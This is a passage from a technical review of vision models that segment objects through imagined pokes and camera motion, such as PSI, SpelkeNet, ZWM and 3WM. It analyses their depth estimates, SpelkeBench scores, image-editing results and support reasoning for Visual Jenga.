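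The segmentation scores of SpelkeNet and PSI also can't isolate the effect of the camera token, because the prompts used to produce them contain both the poke and the token. An experimenter could isolate it by repeating each poke without the token and comparing the flow on the background. The comparison should include scenes with a nearby mug and a distant wall as well as flat scenes, because sliding the camera and turning it produce different patterns of flow.

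### Grouping by camera motion alone

When the experimenter slides the camera 5 cm to the right without poking anything, a network that represents depth correctly predicts that both mugs will shift by 50 pixels and the wall by 10. Grouping pixels by flow separates the mugs from the wall but not from each other, so if one mug overlaps the other in the image and is at nearly the same distance, the two come out as one region.

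The boundary also fades where a mug meets the table. Suppose the tabletop runs from 0.4 to 1 metre away, so its flow falls smoothly from 62.5 to 25 pixels. At the mug's base, the mug and the table are equally far away, and both move by 50 pixels. Higher up, the mug's rim hides part of the table that is 0.8 metres away and moves by 31 pixels. The mug therefore has a crisp outline at the top and none at the bottom. Any threshold low enough to include the whole mug also includes the near part of the table, so it splits a single object, the table, in two.

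Other camera motions, such as sliding up or moving forward, do not solve this. They change the pattern of flow, but depth is still the only property of the scene in the equation. The mugs, table and wall move together relative to the camera, as one rigid body. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019), which covers the geometry of detecting moving objects from a car, treats a static scene as the case with a single relative motion, where motion cannot be used to segment the scene.

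A Spelke object is defined by what moves together when something acts on it, but an imagined camera shift doesn't act on anything in the scene. A segment obtained from such a shift can still overlap well with an annotated mug, because objects often stand in front of more distant things. That overlap would show that the network predicts an abrupt change in depth at the mug's edge, but not that it predicts the handle will move when the body does.

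### Depth and new views

Imagined camera motion is better suited to measuring depth. Bear and colleagues give their conditioned network a photograph x and a small sideways head motion ρ, with no patches from a second frame. They then measure the flow from the photograph to the predicted view:

x_ρ = Ψᴴ(x, ρ)

relative depth = 1 / |Flow(x, x_ρ)|

The mugs' flow is 50 pixels and the wall's is 10. Their reciprocals are 0.02 and 0.1, so the wall is five times as far away as the mugs. The actual distances remain unknown, because doubling both the camera's movement and every distance in the scene would leave the flow unchanged. Bear and colleagues speculate that such thought experiments could help even an animal that can move its head, since real scenes do not stay still while it does so.

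In *Spelke Object Segmentation with Counterfactual World Modeling*, a set of undated slides, Watrous, Kotar and colleagues describe an early version of this conditioning, which added the camera's motion to the squared-error network as one extra patch. They report that it "somewhat works" but gives very blurry pictures, the usual result of squared error. They then turned to predicting tokens.

Lee, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *3D Scene Understanding Through Local Random Access Sequence Modeling*, use a one-billion-parameter network that predicts flow tokens from a single photograph and a camera motion. To estimate depth, they move the imagined camera upwards and invert the length of the flow at each location. Because the camera moves parallel to the image plane without turning, the flow has length fT/Z, where f is the focal length, T is the distance the camera moves and Z is depth, so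 its inverse is proportional to depth. They note that the network may also predict motion of a person in the picture, which adds flow that the camera did not cause, but they found that averaging over several samples still gives reliable depth.

A later network from the same group, 3WM, handles appearance, flow and camera motion together. In *Unified 3D Scene Understanding Through Physical World Modeling*, Lee, Kotar and colleagues (2026) slide its camera downwards instead. The table gives the average relative error, |predicted depth − true depth| / true depth, on three sets of indoor images. NYUv2 shows mostly static rooms, while BONN and TUM include moving people. IndoorDepth, another method that learns without depth labels, appears twice because the two papers report slightly different scores for it.

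| Method | NYUv2 | BONN | TUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRAS flow network (2025) | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.179 |
| IndoorDepth, in the 2025 comparison | 0.120 | 0.167 | 0.213 |
| 3WM (2026) | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.137 |
| IndoorDepth, in the 2026 comparison | 0.116 | 0.154 | 0.205 |

The 2025 network matches IndoorDepth in static rooms and does better when people are present. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models are trained. IndoorDepth learns by assuming that a scene keeps its shape between frames, so it can't learn from moving people, whereas a flow predictor can learn from any video. They set the overall scale for 3WM by matching the median depth, so the figures measure each scene's layout rather than its absolute size.

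An error of 0.084 corresponds to about 4 cm at half a metre. That is accurate enough to tell a mug from the wall, but 4 cm is about half the width of a mug. Averages over whole images do not measure how sharp the depth steps are at object edges, which a segment would depend on.

Aw and colleagues also estimate depth from flow, but they give ZWM a real stereo pair instead of having it predict the second view. ZWM then correctly picks the farther of two marked points more than 90 percent of the time, which shows that it can match surfaces across two views. Predicting the second view from a single photograph is harder because the network has to infer the depth from that one image.

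For new views of a scene, Lee and colleagues do not give the camera's motion to the network that draws the picture. They proceed in four steps:

1. Estimate a depth map of the photograph and turn it into a cloud of points in space.
2. Move the cloud as the desired camera motion requires.
3. Project the points back into the image and record how far each one has shifted.
4. Give the resulting flow to a second network, with seven billion parameters, which draws the new frame.

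The main results use depth maps from Depth Anything V2, a separate network trained on depth labels. They are scored by PSNR, which is measured in decibels and rises as the pixels get closer to the real view. On the WildRGB-D images of single objects, the system reached 17.7 with depth from Depth Anything V2 and 16.7 with depth from its own flow network, against 16.1 for the best rival. On the DL3DV scenes, the same three figures were 18.1, 18.0 and 16.6, but the rival ViewCrafter did better on LPIPS, a measure meant to track how similar two pictures look to people.

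The scores drop only slightly when the flow network uses its own depth, which suggests that it has learned enough about layout to direct a camera. The main scores, though, relied partly on geometry from outside the network. Moving an object in a picture also relies on outside information. Lee and colleagues take the object's outline from SAM and set the flow to zero everywhere else, so the quality of these edits doesn't show that the network can find the outline.

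3WM can also return several different flow fields for the same camera shift, which matters for glass. If a wall is visible through a glass mug half a metre away, that part of the image could move by 50 pixels, matching the mug's surface, or by 10, matching the wall. Averaging the two gives 30 pixels, which would place the mug at 0.83 metres, where there is nothing.

### A camera shift and a poke together

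Watrous and colleagues combine the two interventions. They could no longer use the derivative method for segmentation, because their network samples discrete tokens and that step can't be differentiated. They therefore trained the network to complete a flow field from a photograph, a camera motion and about one percent of the flow. To segment an object, they impose a camera shift to the right and a flow to the right at the chosen point. The network fills in the remaining flow, and they repeat the procedure with other directions and random seeds.

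The direction of the poke matters because when the camera slides right, every stationary point in the image moves left, by an amount that depends on its depth. A leftward poke of 30 pixels on the mug would therefore be ambiguous, since a stationary mug at 0.83 metres would also move 30 pixels left. No stationary point moves right at any depth, so a rightward poke is consistent with the camera's motion only if something in the scene has moved.

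Suppose the camera again slides 5 cm to the right, and the experimenter imposes a flow of 20 pixels to the right on the first mug. Since a stationary mug would have moved 50 pixels to the left, the mug must have travelled 7 cm through the room. Watrous and colleagues score each patch by how closely its predicted flow matches the flow expected of the object, and they keep the patches with a positive score. The dot product of the imposed and predicted flows illustrates how such a score can work, with positive numbers for motion to the right:

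| Region | Flow from the camera alone | Predicted flow with the poke | Product with the poke of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mug | −50 | 18 | 360 |
| Second mug | −50 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Wall | −10 | −10 | −200 |

The second mug now separates from the first, which the camera shift alone could not achieve. The background also gets a negative score instead of one near zero, so the experimenter can use zero as the cut-off and does not need Otsu's method. This advantage shrinks with distance. A hillside 50 metres away moves by only half a pixel, so a small prediction error could make its score positive. The test also does not resolve the mug-and-tray ambiguity, since a tray sliding right with the mug on it fits the same camera motion and poke.

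Watrous and colleagues report that the segments vary widely with the random seed and with the order in which the network fills in the flow. Their examples came from a network with 100 million parameters, and they planned one with seven billion. SpelkeNet and PSI, seven-billion-parameter networks from the same Stanford group, also complete a flow field from a poke, but they hold the camera still.

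Lee and colleagues have 3WM generate the view of someone moving along with a bicycle, so the bicycle stays in the same place in the image while the background changes with the camera's motion. This resembles the display in which the rod travelled with the infants' chair. One could test whether 3WM also treats the travelling object as a unit by fixing one patch of the bicycle's frame in the image and checking whether the wheels stay fixed too. Lee and colleagues use the bicycle to illustrate navigation and do not score it as a segment.

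### Learning to separate the two kinds of motion

In all these procedures, the experimenter decides how the camera moves. In ordinary video nobody does, and a network has to separate the camera's motion from that of objects by itself. Knobel, Zisserman and Asano (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos*, train a network for this purpose, the Structured Dynamics Model (SDM). It builds on DINOv2, a network that turns single images into maps of features, which they leave unchanged. SDM describes the change from one frame's features to the next with two vectors, a primary token p and a residual token r:

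p_t = φ_p(p_{t−1}; f_{t−1}, f_t)

f′_t = ψ_p(f_{t−1}; p_t)

r_t = φ_r(r_{t−1}; f′_t, f_t)

f″_t = ψ_r(f′_t; r_t)

Here f_{t−1} and f_t are the feature maps of two consecutive frames. The first module, φ_p, compares them and updates the primary token. The second, ψ_p, uses that token to turn the earlier map into a first approximation, f′_t, of the later one. The other two modules do the same with the remaining difference to produce the final prediction, f″_t. Since φ_p and φ_r both receive the later frame, SDM summarises a change that has already happened, whereas SpelkeNet forecasts one from a still photograph.

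Nothing in the equations assigns the camera to p and the objects to r. Knobel and colleagues encourage this division with simulated videos from a generator called Kubric, some of which carry one of two simple labels. If the scene is static and only the camera moves, the loss applies to f′_t, so the primary stage has to explain the entire change. If the camera is static, the loss includes a penalty for any change the primary stage makes:

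L = MSE(f″_t, f_t) + 0.5 · MSE(f′_t, f_{t−1})

A quarter of each training batch has the static-scene label and an eighth has the static-camera label. The rest, including all the real video, trains only the final prediction. In one example from a real video of a car on a track, the primary stage corrects the position of the track's edges but increases the error around the car. The residual stage then reduces that error.

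To find out what the tokens contain, Knobel and colleagues assembled a set of tests called ProbeMotion. They train a single linear layer to read camera motion, object motion or the type of action from a token. Kubric provides exact camera and object motions. The real datasets DL3DV and CameraBench test camera motion, while clips from DAVIS2017 and YouTubeVOS with a nearly static camera test object motion, measured by how far an object's centre moves in the image. SSv2, a collection of short action clips, tests the type of action. Swapping the tokens shows how well they separate camera motion from object motion. The first five columns give squared errors, scaled so that always guessing the average scores about 1, and lower is better. The last two give accuracy in percent.

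| Token | Kubric camera | Kubric object | DL3DV | DAVIS2017 | YouTubeVOS | CameraBench | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 85.3 | 23.1 |
| Residual | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 81.1 | 12.0 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 88.0 | 22.1 |

Knobel and colleagues conclude that the tokens specialise, and the primary token is better for camera motion on all three datasets that test it. But the separation is far from complete on Kubric, where the primary token predicts object motion almost as well as the residual token does, and the residual token still carries much of the camera's motion. VGGT, a much larger network trained with geometric labels, has a more selective camera token, with errors of 0.03 for the camera and 0.43 for the object. Part of the overlap on Kubric is to be expected, because its object motions are in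 world coordinates and working them out from images requires some knowledge of the camera. This may be why the two tokens together do best.

The static-camera penalty should push object motion into the residual token, yet in the YouTubeVOS column the primary token predicts object motion better. Knobel and colleagues interpret the primary token p as the dominant source of change rather than as the camera. The penalty applies to what the primary stage does to the features and does not directly limit what the token can contain, so a large object crossing a still picture could end up in the same token as a pan. The labels do contribute to the division between the tokens, since removing either label weakens it. Extracting both tokens together also makes their contents overlap more.

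DeltaTok, which summarises all change between two frames in one token, also performs worse on Kubric, with errors of 0.29 for the camera and 0.35 for the object. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this gap is weaker evidence that splitting the motion helps than the effect of removing the labels is.

SDM does not produce object segments. It has one residual token for the entire scene, so that token would have to represent both motions if two mugs slid in different directions. The ProbeMotion targets for object motion also contain no outlines. One could look for an outline where the residual stage changes the feature map, such as around the car. Knobel and colleagues also applied motion tokens from one clip to the features of a clip with a different object. The features followed the transferred motion briefly and then drifted.

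## How well the segments match annotated objects

SpelkeNet, PSI and ZWM each return a segment for each spot the experimenter pokes. Venkatesh and colleagues built SpelkeBench to measure how well such segments fit real objects. It contains about 550 photographs with human-drawn outlines of things that can move. They introduced it with SpelkeNet in 2025, and the same Stanford group later used it to score PSI and ZWM.

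### What counts as an object in SpelkeBench

About nine tenths of the photographs are high-resolution internet pictures from EntitySeg, a dataset that also includes dense outlines of the regions in each picture. The rest are frames from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings of robots at work. These frames have no outlines, so the group drew its own for 50 of them.

EntitySeg's outlines cover much that is not a Spelke object. Venkatesh and colleagues filtered them in three stages:

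1. They removed every region that EntitySeg classes as "stuff", such as sky, ground and terrain.
2. They looked through the remaining outlines and removed things that do not move in practice, such as kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures.
3. They chose 500 pictures whose remaining outlines all fit Spelke's definition, with a variety of objects, layouts and levels of clutter.

They call the result a 500-image benchmark, although its two parts total 550. Aw and colleagues count 547 images, 496 from EntitySeg and 51 from Open X-Embodiment.

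EntitySeg's annotators had drawn most of the outlines for another purpose. The curators then judged from the still image whether each outlined thing could move, without physically testing it. A high score therefore means that a system agrees with people about which regions are movable objects, which it could in principle do from appearance alone.

The group that built the benchmark also built the models that score highest on it. A test of co-movement needs movable objects, but choosing them puts systems that follow other conventions at a disadvantage. If SAM2, the second version of the Segment Anything Model, responds to a click on a mug by outlining the printed logo, it loses points even though its training encouraged that response. In the third stage, the curators could also leave out pictures with doubtful outlines, so the benchmark probably contains fewer hard cases than ordinary photographs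 do.

Venkatesh and colleagues list Open X-Embodiment among the sources of PSI's training video, so the training may have included video of some of the benchmark's robot scenes, though PSI never received the outlines. Separate scores for the benchmark's two sources would show whether this helped.

### Segmenting from a single point

In the main test, each system receives one point per annotated object and returns one segment. The point is the centre of the outlined region or, if the centre falls outside the region, the point inside it farthest from the edge.

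Besides mIoU, the group reports average recall, which is the share of annotated objects whose segment exceeds a given IoU, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. Closer fits therefore count more. An object with an IoU of 0.75 passes about half of the thresholds, and one with 0.45 passes none.

| System | Source of the segment | Average recall | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Flow pokes in eight directions | 0.541 | 0.681 |
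| SAM2 | Training on human-annotated masks | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| Flow Poke Transformer | PSI's poking procedure on another network | 0.368 | 0.566 |
| MaskFormer | Training on labelled masks | 0.439 | 0.506 |
| CWM | Shifted patches | 0.327 | 0.481 |
| ProMerge | Grouping of a pretrained network's features | 0.342 | 0.431 |
| CutLER | Grouping of a pretrained network's features | 0.321 | 0.423 |
| EISEN | Grouping learned from optical flow | 0.158 | 0.334 |
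| Adaptive Slot Attention | Slots | 0.115 | 0.253 |
| Perception-as-Control | Image animation from a dragged point | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| Force Prompting | Video generation from an applied force | 0.051 | 0.107 |

In a web post about PSI, Venkatesh and colleagues give slightly higher mIoU scores for CutLER (0.446) and ProMerge (0.449), but the ranking stays the same.

The earlier SpelkeNet paper reports an mIoU of 0.6811 for SpelkeNet, 0.6225 for SAM2 and 0.4807 for CWM. SpelkeNet's mIoU, average recall and scores for finding objects without being given a point all match PSI's to every digit printed in the PSI paper, so the two papers provide one result rather than independent confirmation. The SpelkeNet paper also includes a feature readout from DINOv1, a network trained on single images. Its mIoU of 0.499 is slightly higher than CWM's, but its recall is lower.

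PSI's lead over SAM2 is 0.058, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.038 to 0.077, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which objects the benchmark contains. It is less certain how much the lead reflects a difference between the two systems, because a single click is ambiguous. A click on a mug could refer to the logo, the body or the whole mug, so SAM2 returns several masks with a confidence for each. The group scored the mask with the highest confidence. Scoring a random mask instead lowers SAM2's mIoU to 0.590, and scoring the one with the lowest confidence lowers it to 0.501. None of these rules selects the mask that best fits the annotation, so the comparison can't show whether SAM2 found the whole mug but gave the logo a higher confidence. PSI also gets a second pass, in which the program zooms in on the first segment and repeats the pokes, and Venkatesh and colleagues describe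 no equivalent for SAM2.

The scores at the bottom of the table, 0.107 and 0.119, may mean that the generators hardly isolated anything. They belong to Force Prompting and Perception-as-Control, which generate pictures. To get segments from them, the group had each one move the chosen point, measured the optical flow between the original and generated pictures, and split the flow with Otsu's method. If a generator moves the camera instead of the object, the segment may cover the whole picture. Its IoU is then the object's share of the picture, or 0.1 for an object that fills a tenth of it.

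That could happen even in a network with good internal information about objects, if a dragged point or a force is a poor way to control it. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the shapeless flow from Perception-as-Control to imprecise predictions when motion signals are sparse. A low score in this test is therefore weak evidence that a video generator lacks object structure.

The Flow Poke Transformer allows a fairer comparison. A different team, Baumann and colleagues, built it to predict how a scene will move when it is poked. It outputs flow directly, so the Stanford group could apply PSI's segmentation procedure without generating an intermediate picture. It scored 0.566, well above CWM, which suggests that the procedure can find objects in a network its inventors did not design. However, the Stanford group ran this evaluation and all the others on SpelkeBench reported here.

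### A network trained on children's video

PSI learned without object outlines, but its flow tokens came from SEA-RAFT, a flow network trained on labelled motion. ZWM avoids this dependence on labels by measuring flow with its own tracers.

Aw and colleagues trained a version called BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 young children. On SpelkeBench it scores slightly below SAM2 and about as well as versions of Mask2Former, a segmentation network trained on COCO's labelled masks. PSI scores higher than BabyZWM, but BabyZWM's training data included no outlines, labelled flow or robot recordings from Open X-Embodiment, so its result is stronger evidence than PSI's that predicting ordinary video is enough to produce object-like segments.

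BabyZWM's result shows that blurred predictions can't be the only reason for CWM's low score of 0.481, since both networks minimise squared error and take shifted patches as pokes. Details of training and prompting, such as the fixed image corners that ZWM receives, must also matter.

Another version, trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, performed similarly to BabyZWM on most of the tests. Segmentation improved later in training than the other abilities measured. BabyZWM needed about 70 percent of its training to reach 80 percent of its eventual gain in segmentation, compared with about 5 percent for judging which of two points is farther away. Aw and colleagues warn that such differences partly reflect how hard each benchmark is and how it is scored.

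### Finding the objects without a point

When no one supplies a point, each system returns a set of segments for the whole picture. The scoring program compares every segment with every annotated object and finds the best one-to-one matching. An annotated object without a partner counts as zero in the mIoU. Precision is the share of the system's segments that match an object closely enough, and recall is the share of annotated objects that find such a match. Both are averages over the same thresholds as before. The F1 score combines them:

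F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Precision | Recall | mIoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| PSI | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| ProMerge | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CutLER | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Flow Poke Transformer | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

SAM2 has the best mIoU and the worst F1 because surplus segments don't lower mIoU. Suppose a picture has four annotated objects, a mug, a tray, a spoon and a plate. One system returns 30 segments, including a logo, several shadows and the wall. Its best matches for the four objects have IoUs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so its mIoU is 0.70. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, it finds three of the four objects, but its other 27 segments count as errors, so its F1 is 0.18. A second system returns five segments, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for the four objects. Its mIoU is only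 0.525, but two of its five segments are correct, so its F1 is 0.44.

Precision and recall in the table are based on the same matches, so dividing recall by precision gives the approximate number of segments per annotated object. This ratio is about 5.6 for SAM2, 1.3 for PSI and 0.8 for ProMerge.

SAM2's mIoU of 0.68 helps to interpret its lower score of 0.623 in the single-point test. The matching step gives each object the most suitable of all the masks SAM2 proposes, and SAM2 then does as well as PSI does with a point. The comparison is loose because the two tests run SAM2 differently, but it suggests that SAM2's proposals usually include a good outline of the object and that SAM2 has no way to identify which proposal moves as a unit. If so, PSI's advantage lies more in choosing the right grouping than in tracing it accurately.

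Precision also depends on which regions are annotated. SpelkeBench has no outlines for walls and sinks, so a perfect mask of a wall counts as an error. PSI tends to avoid such regions because it pokes only places with a high motion probability, while SAM2 has no instruction to leave them out. This difference is useful for a robot that clears a table, but it doesn't mean that SAM2's extra masks are badly drawn.

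PSI's F1 is only 0.02 higher than ProMerge's, and the group's test gives p = 0.082 for the difference. ProMerge has significantly higher precision, while PSI has clearly better recall and mIoU. The group scored ProMerge and CutLER without their last stage, in which a separate network learns from the extracted masks and may clean them up. They left it out for fairness because PSI has no equivalent.

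PSI's mIoU falls from 0.681 to 0.57 without a point. In the SpelkeNet paper, Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor flow from some automatically chosen poke locations, or the clustering step. They propose training a segmentation network on the discovered segments, much as CutLER and ProMerge do in the stage that the comparison omits.

### What PSI's score depends on

Venkatesh and colleagues varied parts of PSI's procedure one at a time in the single-point test. One comparison shows how much poking in several directions helps. The middle column gives the mIoU when each poke at the same spot has a new direction, and the right-hand column gives it when the program repeats one poke with new random samples.

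| Number | Different pokes | Repeated samples of one poke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| 2 | 0.596 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.642 | 0.627 |
| 8 | 0.679 | 0.645 |

Repeated samples help because averaging them reduces the effect of chance events in any single predicted future. New directions help more, as we would expect from the examples of the dragged tray and the swaying curtain.

The number of sequential steps matters less. With eight pokes and fully parallel sampling, the mIoU is 0.641. Sampling sequentially for 64 steps raises it to 0.672, and 256 steps to 0.677. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that a few steps capture most of the dependencies between locations. The parallel score exceeds SAM2's 0.623, so most of PSI's success on this benchmark does not depend on modeling which motions occur together in the same future. A breakdown by type of object would show how much more such modeling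 matters for people and cloth.

Larger networks scored higher, with an mIoU of 0.617 for 100 million parameters, 0.672 for one billion and 0.680 for seven billion. The last gain, of 0.008, is weak evidence of improvement, because the paper also gives two values, 0.679 and 0.672, for what appears to be the same setting of eight pokes, one sample and 64 steps. The scores for the one-billion-parameter network match those for 64 sequential steps. This suggests that the group ran the other comparisons on that network, and that the rise from 0.587 to 0.679 was measured on it rather than on the full PSI.

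The largest difference comes from the kind of poke. The group trained a variant without flow tokens, called PSI-RGB, and poked it by copying a patch to a new place, as in CWM. It scored 0.576, compared with 0.681 for PSI. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the gap to flow being a more natural way to control the model. That is plausible, given the trouble with pasted pixels. But PSI-RGB also wasn't trained on flow, and the group had to recover its motion from a generated picture instead of reading it directly. Testing the full PSI with both kinds of poke would better isolate the effect of the poke.

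The same comparison lists CWM with an average recall of 0.158 and an mIoU of 0.334, exactly the figures that the main results give for EISEN. The row is almost certainly a copying error, because the main results, the SpelkeNet paper and the web post all give CWM 0.327 and 0.481. The supplement that Venkatesh and colleagues published with the conference version of the paper, where PSI is called PhyWM, still contains the same figures. With the corrected mIoU, PSI-RGB improves on CWM by 0.095 rather than 0.242, so the gain from CWM to PSI-RGB is about the same as the gain from PSI-RGB to PSI.

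### Moving objects in photographs

Segments that match an object's outline can be used to move the object in an image. The group tested this use on 3DEditBench, which Lee and colleagues had introduced with their 2025 network. It contains 100 real photographs, each with a point on an object, a movement in space such as a rotation, and a picture of the actual scene after that movement.

An editing program needs a mask marking the pixels to move. If the mask covers the body of a mug but misses the handle, the program moves the body and leaves the handle where it was. Venkatesh and colleagues gave four editing programs masks that PSI and SAM2 had produced from the same points. Edit adherence is the IoU between the moved object in the edited picture and in the true one. LPIPS measures visual similarity, and lower scores are better.

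| Editing program | Adherence, PSI mask | Adherence, SAM2 mask | LPIPS, PSI mask | LPIPS, SAM2 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.776 | 0.633 | 0.161 | 0.183 |
| Perception-as-Control | 0.679 | 0.536 | 0.195 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion-as-Shader | 0.640 | 0.503 | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| DiffusionHandles | 0.576 | 0.495 | 0.364 | 0.419 |

All four programs do better with PSI's masks. The choice of mask can matter as much as the choice of program. For example, Diffusion-as-Shader with a PSI mask follows the requested edit slightly better than PSI's own editor does with a SAM2 mask. The SpelkeNet paper lists the second row's scores under a different program, LightningDrag, so one of the two labels is presumably wrong.

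This test has an advantage over SpelkeBench because the correct answer comes from an object that has moved, rather than from someone's judgement of a still picture. For PSI's editor, the gain in adherence is 0.143 (95 percent confidence interval 0.064 to 0.223). The interval is wide because the test uses only 100 photographs. The gain on SSIM, which measures structural similarity between the pictures, is 0.016 and could easily be due to chance.

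Edit adherence also measures overlap, so like SpelkeBench it favors masks that cover the whole object. SAM2 was again given only a single click. Someone editing a photograph could also click on the handle, and the test doesn't measure how much of PSI's advantage would remain if they did.

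## Scenes where moving together and being one object differ

A co-movement segment can be accurate and still not match an object. If a mug stands on a tray, a correct segment for the tray includes the mug, so its IoU with the tray's outline is at most 0.75 in the earlier example.

Moving together is therefore not sufficient for being one object. Nor is it necessary, at least in the everyday sense of the word. The lid of a laptop can turn while the base stays on the table, and someone can lift one corner of a napkin without shifting the opposite corner. The formal definition of a Spelke object separates the mug from the tray, but it also splits the laptop at its hinge. The result of a single virtual poke depends on which thing the experimenter pokes and in which direction:

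| Pair | Poke the first | Poke the second |
|---|---|---|
| Body and handle of a mug | Handle follows | Body follows |
| Tray and the mug on it | Mug follows | Tray stays |
| Base and lid of a laptop | Lid follows | Base stays if the lid turns on its hinge |
| Mug and a spoon touching its right side | Spoon follows if the mug moves right | Mug follows if the spoon moves left |
| Opposite corners of a napkin | Other corner follows only a long pull | Other corner follows only a long pull |

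### Poking from both sides

Belonging to the same object is a symmetric relation, since if a mug's handle belongs with its body, the body belongs with the handle. Support has a direction, because a tray carries the mug standing on it. Poking the tray moves both whether the mug is part of the tray or only stands on it, but poking the mug moves the tray with it only if they are one object.

Let w(a→b) be the probability that b moves when the experimenter pokes a. A program could group a and b only if the smaller of w(a→b) and w(b→a) is high. It would then group the body and handle if their values are 0.9 and 0.8, but not the tray and mug if theirs are 0.9 and 0.1. After finding the mug, the program could also subtract it from the tray's segment, which would raise the IoU in the example from 0.75 to 1.

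The laptop shows a limit of this test. Its base carries the lid, but a gentle push on the lid doesn't move the base, which is the same pattern as the tray and mug. A longer pull can distinguish them, because the base has to follow the lid once the hinge reaches the end of its range, while the tray never has to follow the mug.

*What If* (Baumann, Stracke and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of poking from both sides with its Flow Poke Transformer, using a picture of an animal's paw on top of a person's hand. For each point, the network returns a weighted mixture of Gaussian distributions over possible motions, so separate outcomes appear as separate peaks. When the paw moves down, the hand's distribution has one peak, because the paw forces the hand down. When the hand moves down, the paw's distribution has two peaks, one for following and one for staying put. This single example shows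 that the network can produce this asymmetry, but not how reliably.

Asymmetry alone is also weak evidence of support. PSI receives a poke as if it were an observed motion, so w(a→b) is a conditional probability. If the network's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives:

w(a→b) / w(b→a) = P(b moves) / P(a moves)

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities before any poke. Suppose the mug moves in 30 percent of futures, the tray in 10 percent, and both in 9 percent. Then w(tray→mug) is 0.9 and w(mug→tray) is 0.3. If a child moves in 20 percent of futures, a ball in 50 percent, and both in 14 percent, then w(child→ball) is 0.7 and w(ball→child) is 0.28. The ratio is similar, although the child isn't carrying the ball. The value of w(tray→mug) suggests support because it is close to 1, which means the tray hardly ever moves without the mug.

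### How a symmetric matrix loses the direction

SpelkeNet's affinity matrix can't record which object supports the other, because each entry is a dot product, which is the same in either order. PSI's main procedure doesn't use the matrix, but Venkatesh and colleagues describe a version that does in the supplement to the PSI paper.

Suppose the program pokes the mug once and the tray once, each time by 10 pixels to the right. The mug moves by 9 pixels in both cases, while the tray moves by 1 pixel when the mug is the target and by 9 when the tray is. If we leave out the vertical components, which are all zero, the descriptors are (9, 9) for the mug and (1, 9) for the tray. The resulting affinities are:

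| | Mug | Tray | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 162 | 90 | 0 |
| Tray | 90 | 82 | 0 |

The tray now has a higher affinity with the mug than with itself. If the wall covers 6,000 pixels, Otsu's method groups the mug and tray together in both rows. The program then discards every poked location inside the merged segment, so it never searches for the mug separately.

The tray's first entry of 1 still records the difference, but the dot product adds that entry's contribution to the much larger one from the other poke. The outcome also depends on where the pokes land. With three pokes on the mug and one on the tray, the same calculation separates the mug from the tray. A matrix with one row per poked location and one column per responding location would keep the direction of the effect, because the tray's response to a poke on the mug and the mug's response to a poke on the tray would be different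 entries.

Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of a household robot that clears a table. The robot has to work out that the food will travel with the plate, but that a napkin lying on the plate is a separate thing. Poking the plate moves both the food and the napkin. Poking the napkin shows that it can leave without the plate, but poking a potato on the plate would show the same thing. The robot can learn from co-movement what will come along when it lifts the plate, but not which of those things should count as part of the plate.

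### Taking a stack apart

PSI can give these relations a direction. When Venkatesh and colleagues poke the object at the bottom of a stack, the expected displacement map shows motion in everything the object supports. They turn this into a graph with an arrow from each object O_i to each other object O_j, weighted by the probability that the second moves if the first does:

w_ij = P_motion(O_j | O_i moves)

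They describe a "movability score" for how freely an object can move without disturbing others. The formula they print is for its opposite, the motion influence score, which averages the arrows leaving an object in a scene with N objects:

I[O_i] = (1/(N − 1)) Σ w_ij, over all j ≠ i

An object with low influence is easy to remove. Suppose a mug stands on a tray and the tray lies on a book. Poking the mug moves the tray with probability 0.1 and the book with probability 0, so the mug's influence, the average of the two, is 0.05. Poking the tray moves the mug with probability 0.9 and the book with probability 0.2, so its influence is 0.55. Poking the book moves each of the others with probability 0.9, so its influence is 0.9. The mug has the lowest influence and should be removed first. With the mug gone, the tray's influence is 0.2 and the book's is still 0.9, so the tray should be removed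 next.

Venkatesh and colleagues use this procedure for Visual Jenga, the task of removing objects one at a time without leaving anything unsupported. At each step they apply a large poke that moves the least influential object out of the image, then delete it from the graph. Their qualitative demonstrations, including three real scenes of increasing difficulty in the supplement, show sensible removal orders, but the paper gives no success rate. The influence score combines support with sideways contact, so a box wedged between two others can score high without supporting anything.

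*Visual Jenga* (Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros, 2025), which introduced the task, did measure success, and its method involves no motion. The method erases an object, has an image generator fill the gap several times, and measures how much the replacements vary. If it erases a cat on a table, many different things could take the cat's place. If it erases the table, the generator keeps drawing something that could hold up the cat. The object with the most varied replacements is removed first. The paper compares this method with three simple rules on 668 pairs of objects from NYUv2's indoor images, 40 harder pairs called HardParse, and 56 full scenes that a person judged. The figures are percentages of correct orders.

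| Rule | NYUv2 pairs | HardParse pairs | Full scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied replacements first | 91.3 | 65 | 71.4 |
| Smallest first | 90.1 | 50 | 42.9 |
| Highest in the picture first | 59.1 | 52 | 41.1 |
| Nearest to the camera first | 37.6 | 53 | 8.9 |

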